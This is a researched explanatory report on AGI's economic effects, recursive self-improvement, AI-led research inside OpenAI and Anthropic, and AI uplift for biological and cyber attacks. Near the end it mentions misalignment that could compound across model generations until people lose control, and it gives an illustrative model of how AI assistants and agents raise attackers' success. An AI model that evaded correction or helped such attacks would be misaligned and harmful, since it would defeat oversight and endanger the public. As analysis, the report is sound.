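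How soon the cap would take effect depends on the supply of computers. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy's computers can perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. The 10²¹ estimate dates from 2023 and is already too low, and good software might need far less computation than a brain. Even so, AGI could become cheap enough to do most jobs only long after it is first built.

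Restrepo describes two kinds of transition. If computing power is the limit, machines take over tasks gradually as automating them becomes affordable, and total wages rise smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough affects an occupation all at once. People whose work machines can't yet do may earn large wage premiums, then lose them suddenly when machines can do the last of their tasks.

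Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, and if they could earn more there, a competitive economy would already have moved them into it. This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because Restrepo's proof compares the world after AGI with an economy that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after the collapse also equal those of an economy in which machines do nothing. Under both results, wages can fall a long way from a peak that people had reached by working alongside machines. Restrepo's guarantee covers only total wages, so many individuals could lose, and it can fail if the zone has to compete with the rest of the economy for land or energy.

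### Weak links and economic growth

These models describe where an economy ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Jones and Tonetti try to estimate the speed from the history of US automation. They call the tasks that limit production "weak links", because total output can be no greater than the scarcest task allows.

They find that automation has mattered mainly because it moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital). On this account, machines have already taken over most of the tasks of 1950 without putting most people out of work.

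The estimate rests on weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the measured rate of automation, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their examples of partial automation produce small gains. If AI made all the work that software does infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5, because software makes up only about 2% of the economy. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, the gain would be less than 20% with σ at 0.3. This calculation holds the output of all other work fixed, which assumes that people who lose cognitive jobs add nothing elsewhere. If those people raised the output of the remaining work by half, GDP would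 rise by nearly 80%. Small estimates of this kind therefore depend partly on that assumption.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation also speeds up the production of new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, growth in their central case reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the existing trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must leave out whatever would stop the acceleration, such as limited land or energy.

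For about 75 years in the slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same as one that will always need people for 3% of tasks. After that, growth explodes in the first economy and falls to a low rate in the second, because it can then go no faster than people improve. If this is right, people could not use growth figures to predict whether full automation was coming.

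Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) rejects such slow growth and predicts at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to the importance economists give to weak links.

Older forecasts were lower still. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, based on how much of the economy it would affect and how much it would save there. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the choices behind this estimate and arrived at 0.7 points. Both estimates came before AI agents that could do a day's programming, and neither was about AGI.

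Weak links delay the economic gains from AI more than the harms. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that large gains require AI to strengthen nearly every link, while an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would do little for overall growth, but it could help someone hack the financial system.

### Employment and productivity since ChatGPT

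The best-known evidence on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compares employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

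The sample shows no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

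The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and base pay has not followed the same pattern. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment has been flat or has grown where they mostly use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at replacing book learning than knowledge gained through experience, and new graduates have mostly book learning.

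They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

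Later studies disagree. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations are not losing jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones, which fits the fall in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

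Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on employment in the summer of 2026 because they thought this might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for one to show. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made no difference. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

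The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and becomes a shop manager lowers employment in exposed occupations but does not add to unemployment. If many graduates did this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would find a gap where Fairlie and Wu found no change. This would be a mild version of what the simple model predicts, with people moving to work that machines do not do. In the model they move instantly and lose nothing by it, whereas here people at the start of their careers seem to be worse off. Different measures do not explain all of the disagreement, since Kaymak did find higher unemployment in exposed occupations. The evidence for an effect on young workers is suggestive but not settled, and the evidence against mass unemployment so far is strong.

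There is less evidence on productivity. One estimate appears in an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, which AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes at length. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. This implied a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures describe early adoption better than they describe late 2026.

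### Whether AI will spread slowly

The low share of working hours in 2024 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, that no level of ability will lead to sudden economic effects. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy because companies had to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments had to adapt laws. Even the industrial revolution, which was remarkable for how long its growth lasted, brought average growth of less than 3% a year.

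On this view, a company could build a system that met a definition of AGI and very little would change the next day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, for example, that no AI, however able, could do everything a medical researcher does unless society let it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not allow. In the simple model, *s* therefore depends on permission and organisation as well as ability. They also expect people to keep moving to tasks that machines do not yet do, and the weakest sector to hold back long-term growth.

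The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, replies that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. But one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A general-purpose system that understands ordinary language needs much less preparation than earlier software, because a lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal.

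Surveys like these show how quickly people start using AI for help, which is different from letting it do the job. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still examines the patient, makes the decision and takes responsibility for it. So the surveys weaken the argument about bottlenecks less than the percentages suggest. AI Futures would answer that future systems will be able to take over the whole job, and that AI could help remove obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

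Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with AI Futures about how AI gets better at practical work. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because each improvement required more driving on real roads, and safety limited how fast that driving could increase. AI Futures notes that some teenagers learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours. If AI could learn as much from each hour of experience as a person does, this limit would largely disappear. Whether future systems will be able to do so is an open question that the history of earlier technologies cannot settle.

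Some effects also depend less on wide adoption than others. Wages and growth across a whole economy depend on what millions of firms do. But the AI Futures account focuses on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a few organisations in each group could adopt AI quickly while most of the economy changed slowly. AI companies matter most in that account because they could use AI to develop better AI. Slow diffusion is therefore a better reason to expect gradual changes in employment than in military power.

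### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, after a workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. They agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, which they define as "humans in the cloud". Before then, they expect that people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. They also expect industries to hand over work gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them.

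They also agree that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. Such systems would by definition be at least as good as people at learning new tasks, so a displaced worker could not escape by switching to another task. The same break occurs in the simple model when *s* reaches 1. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, particularly if it spent a long period as good as top humans at most jobs but not all. Korinek and Suh's model gives one reason to think so, since wages in it can collapse while people still have an advantage at some tasks.

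The remaining dispute is mainly about whether the condition will be met. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They say their framework will have failed if strong AGI arrives within a decade. The framework might still be useful if strong AGI came gradually over a much longer period, though they consider that end point too distant to plan for.

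Both sides expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing tests within a few years, but they disagreed about how closely those scores would reflect its ability to do real work. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model that can fix every bug in a test set may still be far from doing a software engineer's job. The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap but thinks it is smaller. Neither group would have been very surprised if AI in 2029 still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

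They agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast already looks too cautious after the mathematical results of 2026, although people guided some of that work. Their forecast that most people would still have jobs has held up so far.

### Bottlenecks as something to reform

A year after the joint essay, Kapoor and colleagues restated the normal-technology position when they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They now describe advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they still hold that how fast society changes will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities.

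Kapoor and two colleagues place themselves on a chart whose axes are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same position, because those critics also treat AI's abilities as deciding everything. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and want to make AI fit existing professions and institutions. The "missing quadrant" of the title is for people who take both seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues think there are too few of them.

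Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the difference with medicine. An enthusiast might say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic might answer that AI can speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the trials but should also ask how to make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations or by changing how regulators work.

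This position is more active than that of *AGI is not a milestone*, which used bottlenecks mainly as a reason to doubt predictions of sudden change. It also makes the forecast of gradual change less certain. If institutions do learn to test drugs, approve products and reorganise work much faster, patients and customers will benefit sooner, but workers will have less time to move to other tasks.

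## AI systems that do AI research

AI companies can adopt AI faster than almost anyone else, because their staff understand it and do most of their work on computers. If AI speeds up their research, more capable models arrive sooner, and so do the effects of using them. For example, an AI that could run a whole cyberattack or replace most accountants might appear in 2030 instead of 2034.

Recursive self-improvement may require much less than AGI. A person who improves language models reads papers, thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, runs it and works out what the results mean. All of this happens on a computer, and none of it requires knowledge of law, nursing or plumbing. A system that could do only this work would fall well short of "humans in the cloud", but it could still start recursive self-improvement.

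### The loop and the number r

Better software lets a company get more out of the chips it already has. "Software" here means training methods, data, the tools around a model, and every other source of progress except extra computing power. If a new method halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the company can run twice as many of them to look for the next improvement. But the easiest ideas tend to come first, so the next improvement usually takes more research than the last.

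Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which of these effects is stronger. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Total research must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) to double efficiency once, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, the workforce also doubles each time, which halves the time needed:

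time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 10.7 months. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, so the second takes about 16 months. The gap between the two cases is small at first but soon becomes very large.

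| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times the efficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6 years |

If *r* stays above 1, the formula implies that efficiency will double infinitely many times within a finite period, about nine years if *r* is 1.2. No real program can become infinitely efficient, so *r* would have to fall at some point. Nobody knows how much efficiency can be gained before that happens.

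The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*. Automation could shorten it greatly by adding a huge workforce all at once. If the first doubling took one month and *r* was 0.7, ten doublings would take about four and a half years, less than in the last row of the table. Progress could therefore be very fast for a while even with *r* below 1, though it would gradually slow down instead of continuing to accelerate.

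### How a human step or a shortage of chips breaks the loop

The formula assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of it, and nothing could replace their work, research could go at most ten times as fast as before, just as the last human tasks limit a whole economy. At that limit, extra AI researchers would add nothing. Each doubling would still need more research than the last, but research would no longer speed up, so each would take 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the one before. Even with *r* at 1.2, a doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one that took 21.

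Better AI might also take over the research tasks that still require people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of progress separately. Efficiency gains produce more AI research from each unit of computing power, while capability gains shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. If every task is necessary, a million copies of an AI that can't judge which ideas are promising will still depend on people who can. The feedback loop of AI improving AI would then need capability gains as well as efficiency gains.

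A shortage of computing power could also break the loop, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. A company with a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips could not run a thousand times as many experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the chips needed to run experiments, to run the AI researchers, and to train the final model. A shortage of chips for any of these uses, or of data, could weaken the loop.

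How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. More researchers could design experiments more carefully, or test ideas on small models and predict how they would work on large ones. But some methods that help small models may fail on large ones, and nobody can be sure without trying them on large models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the disagreement into an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

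d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*^φ *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is the computing power for research, and *L* is the combined research labour of people and AI. *F* combines *K* and *L* into an amount of research effort. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and θ sets the overall scale.

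Whitfill and Wu then hold the number of chips fixed and ask when *A* would grow explosively. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between computing power and labour:

- If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace computing power, and growth is explosive when φ + λ > 1. This is the condition *r* > 1 in other symbols, with *r* equal to λ/(1 − φ).
- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, and growth is explosive only when φ > 1.

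The second condition would require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that even a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is below 1, a company would probably need more chips to keep accelerating its research, and more chips require factories, power stations and construction workers.

### Estimates of r and σ

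A common way to estimate *r* is to compare how fast software has improved in some field with how fast research effort has grown there. If total research doubled twice while efficiency doubled three times, *r* would be 1.5. Whitfill and Wu cite work of this kind by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, who found that *r* could exceed 1, though their evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, to simulate what would happen after AI took over AI research. Values in this range can produce either a rapid slowdown or an explosion. Forethought also assumes that half of recent AI progress came from extra computing power and half from better software. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would therefore have to improve twice as fast as it has recently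 to keep overall AI progress at its usual rate.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how much computing power AI companies used per researcher between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

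Their first model treats all computing power alike and gives σ = 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. Their second counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments have needed more computing power as the models have grown, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would not speed up progress without more experiments.

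The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. They had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

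Later evidence from OpenAI is also mixed. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This suggests that AI labour can make up for some loss of chips. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) suggests that researchers want to run more experiments than their chips allow. When the company restricted work on its Astra model in August, chip use for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%, and work on other models quickly took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

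### How much of the research AI does now

OpenAI announced in the same report that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. People still chose what to work on, judged the results and decided which systems to scale up, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

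A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often the agents succeed without help. EconoTimes reports the main estimates:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If the researchers learned to choose tasks that agents do well, success rates would rise even if the agents did not improve.

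Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records, and Claude studied how staff and AI carried them out, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A separate copy of Claude then rated how automated each kind of task was. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

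The two companies' figures can't be compared directly, because one is a success rate and the other is a share of all work. Anthropic's figure also relies on an AI's judgement of its own contribution. Both figures changed rapidly over a few months, but neither measures how much faster the models themselves are improving.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR estimated the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They found that the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure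 fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If the speed-up is 90%, AI would account for about 72 percentage points of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But nobody ran a controlled experiment. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

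Progress has sped up before without much help from AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more training by trial and error. A one-off improvement in method can thus produce a speed-up about as large as the one METR measured. Showing that the feedback loop is under way would require the pace to keep rising as AI takes over more of the work.

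### Research that reviewers reject

The main doubt about these figures is that they mostly cover tasks somebody else has already defined. The two agent-written papers that expert reviewers rejected in the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues came from a more open-ended test by CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, realistic work. The agents had managed all the engineering, so they probably fell short in choosing the question and judging what the results showed, which are the human steps that could slow the loop.

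According to The Rundown AI, researchers at OpenAI have made similar complaints about the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop" they produced. The researchers said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in their interviews, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key training insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

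Some evidence suggests that AI judgement is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in someone else's project is still easier than choosing a project. Two rejected papers are also a small sample. The CRUX result is good evidence that agents could not replace a whole research team at the time of the test. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because a company can gain a lot from agents that only do the engineering while its own staff supply the ideas.

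More output also gives people more to check. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing them, and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can use Lean, a computer program, to check formal proofs, but AI researchers have no equivalent for confirming that a new training method will work on a much larger model, so they have to pay to run the experiment.

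### From AGI to superintelligence

The definition of AGI does not imply that superintelligence would soon follow, though many predictions assume it would because AGI could do AI research. People already have general intelligence, and thousands of very able ones have worked on AI for decades without quickly producing anything far more intelligent than themselves. AGI would add more researchers of the same quality. If good ideas are getting harder to find and experiments need scarce chips, those researchers might take a long time to get much further. The first AGI might also need so much computing power that its owner could run only a few copies.

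The usual reply is that a company could copy an AI researcher as many times as its chips allow and run the copies day and night, which it can't do with its best human scientist. More importantly, the copies could improve themselves. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that human intelligence improves many things, but people have not substantially improved human brains. With AI, the most capable minds could work directly on improving themselves, and each improvement would make the next one faster.

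AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, was not persuaded, because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate everything around them. A growing company can invest its profits to grow faster, for example, but it usually runs into competition or saturates its market long before it takes over the economy. AI Impacts would change its mind if quantitative models of the relevant relationships suggested very fast growth. Later researchers have built such models, but their results depend on *r* and σ, which nobody has measured well.

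The loop could also produce a lot of AI without producing superintelligence. More efficient software directly allows more copies of the same AI to run, or the same number to run at lower cost. Whitfill and Wu note that explosive growth in algorithm quality would imply explosive growth in intelligence only if a model's intelligence keeps rising without limit as it gets more effective computing power for training. A million more researchers as good as today's would change the world in many ways, but they might still miss an idea that one much better researcher would see.

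The reply shows that AGI would probably speed up AI research, but not how far the speedup would go. The loop could also start well before AGI. By the time people agreed that AGI had arrived, AI might already be far better than humans at science and software, or the loop might already have used up the easy improvements.

### How often progress jumps

Sudden leaps in technology have been rare. AI Impacts measures a leap by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Computer chess, for example, made slightly more than five years of progress at once in 2007. When AI Impacts published its unfinished count, it had verified only around five leaps of more than ten years, although it knew of several other likely cases. It excludes measures that start from zero, because the first unit of any new product would count as an infinite leap.

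One argument for a leap at AGI is that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could be copied millions of times almost immediately. AI Impacts replies that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can reach every computer in a day, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying causes a leap only if the new system is already much better than its predecessor, and companies tend to release a series of models, each somewhat better than the last.

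This base rate is a good reason to doubt that AGI will appear overnight. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the loop, which doesn't need a sudden leap. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, each doubling takes only about 11% less time than the one before, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in about six years. Someone who looked only for jumps would miss this until it was well under way. The acceleration that METR measured would also not count as a jump, since two years of progress in one year is far less than ten years in a single step.

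### What a faster pace does to risk

Faster AI progress gives institutions less time to respond to each new ability. If a company releases a much better model every six months and a law takes two years to pass, four new models appear while legislators work on it. At twice the pace there would be eight, and the law might address problems that are no longer the most important. AI could help officials draft rules, but elections, court cases and public debate would take about as long as before.

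AI might also help safety research keep up. OpenAI gives this as one reason to automate research, and by its own count, its work on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Some of that increase came from new hires and from staff who moved over after a security incident. But OpenAI warns that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Safety research includes some open-ended questions that agents handle badly, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well elsewhere. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than work on these questions, the gap between them will grow even though both are moving faster.

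If each generation of AI helps to train the next, a subtle flaw in one might also pass to its successors before anyone noticed. Anthropic has warned that if AI fully automates its own development, rare cases of misalignment might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). People could catch such flaws by checking each generation thoroughly, but checking takes time, and a company in a race would be tempted to do less of it.

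Current systems do not seem to have reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

As progress speeds up, the same lead in time also produces a larger gap in software efficiency. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, but one is six months behind the other. At first the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. After ten doublings it is about 2.6 times as efficient, although the follower is still six months behind. Whitfill and Wu quote a similar prediction from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that "a temporary lead could be parlayed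 into a durable advantage".

The lead would shrink if the follower could copy the leader's methods, which has often happened in AI. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so the company evidently thinks its rivals could learn a lot from that information. If progress is limited by experiments, which need chips, a follower with more chips could overtake a leader with better AI researchers. But if AI labour can largely replace experiments, the leader's advantage would keep growing, and rivals and governments would have little time to respond.

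## Biological and cyber attacks

If AI improves faster, attackers get new abilities sooner. A specialist tool can improve one step of an attack, a general assistant can advise on many steps, and an agent can carry them out. The kind of help matters because a serious attack usually has several steps and fails if any goes wrong.

### An attack with five steps

Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and an unskilled attacker has a 30% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much each kind of help could change the result.

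| Help | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all five | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.24% | – |
| Specialist tool | 90% for one step, 30% for the rest | 0.73% | 3 times |
| General assistant | 60% | 7.8% | 32 times |
| Agent | 94% (60% per try, with up to three tries) | 72% | About 300 times |

The specialist tool is much better than the assistant at its own step, but an attacker with the assistant is over ten times as likely to succeed as one with the specialist tool. The agent in the table is no more skilled than a person with the assistant, but it does better because it can retry each step at little cost. Even an agent with the unskilled attacker's 30% chance per try would complete the attack 12% of the time if it had three tries at every step. Attackers can therefore gain a lot from speed and low cost alone.

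Retries help attackers only if each failure uses little time and few resources. A failed attempt to break into a computer may take seconds and cost a few cents, while a failed laboratory experiment can waste weeks of work and scarce materials. One very hard step also limits the whole attack. If AI made four of an attack's five steps certain to succeed but the fifth still had a 1% chance, the attack would succeed 1% of the time. Defenders can therefore focus on making one step very hard, as long as attackers have no way around it.

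### Design models and language models in biology

The specialist tools in biology are design models. Many of them learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and they can propose new sequences or predict what a sequence will do. Researchers have known for years that such software could be misused. In *Dual use of artificial intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues showed that software for finding medicines could also propose toxic molecules. Scientists now use AI to design new viruses, and this research is moving faster than its regulation, according to Pappas (2026), in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*

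A design model is most useful to someone who already knows what to ask for, can judge the answer and has a laboratory to make the result. It would raise the chance of success at one step and might also make a successful attack more harmful. The five-step example leaves out the second effect because it covers only whether an attack works.

General language models usually know less about any particular protein than design models do, but they can explain, plan and troubleshoot at every stage. The main worries are therefore what experts could do with design models and how many more people could attempt an attack with language models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, biologists report using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools. An agent built on a language model can also operate specialist software, which combines the two kinds of help.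 Hattab (2026), in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence*, argues that both kinds of model make misuse easier, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much.

### Whether language models help beginners in the laboratory

Language models do very well on written tests of biology. They outperform experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They also help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice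 using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well.

None of this involved hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help people do such work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

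The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training but no technical instruction, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

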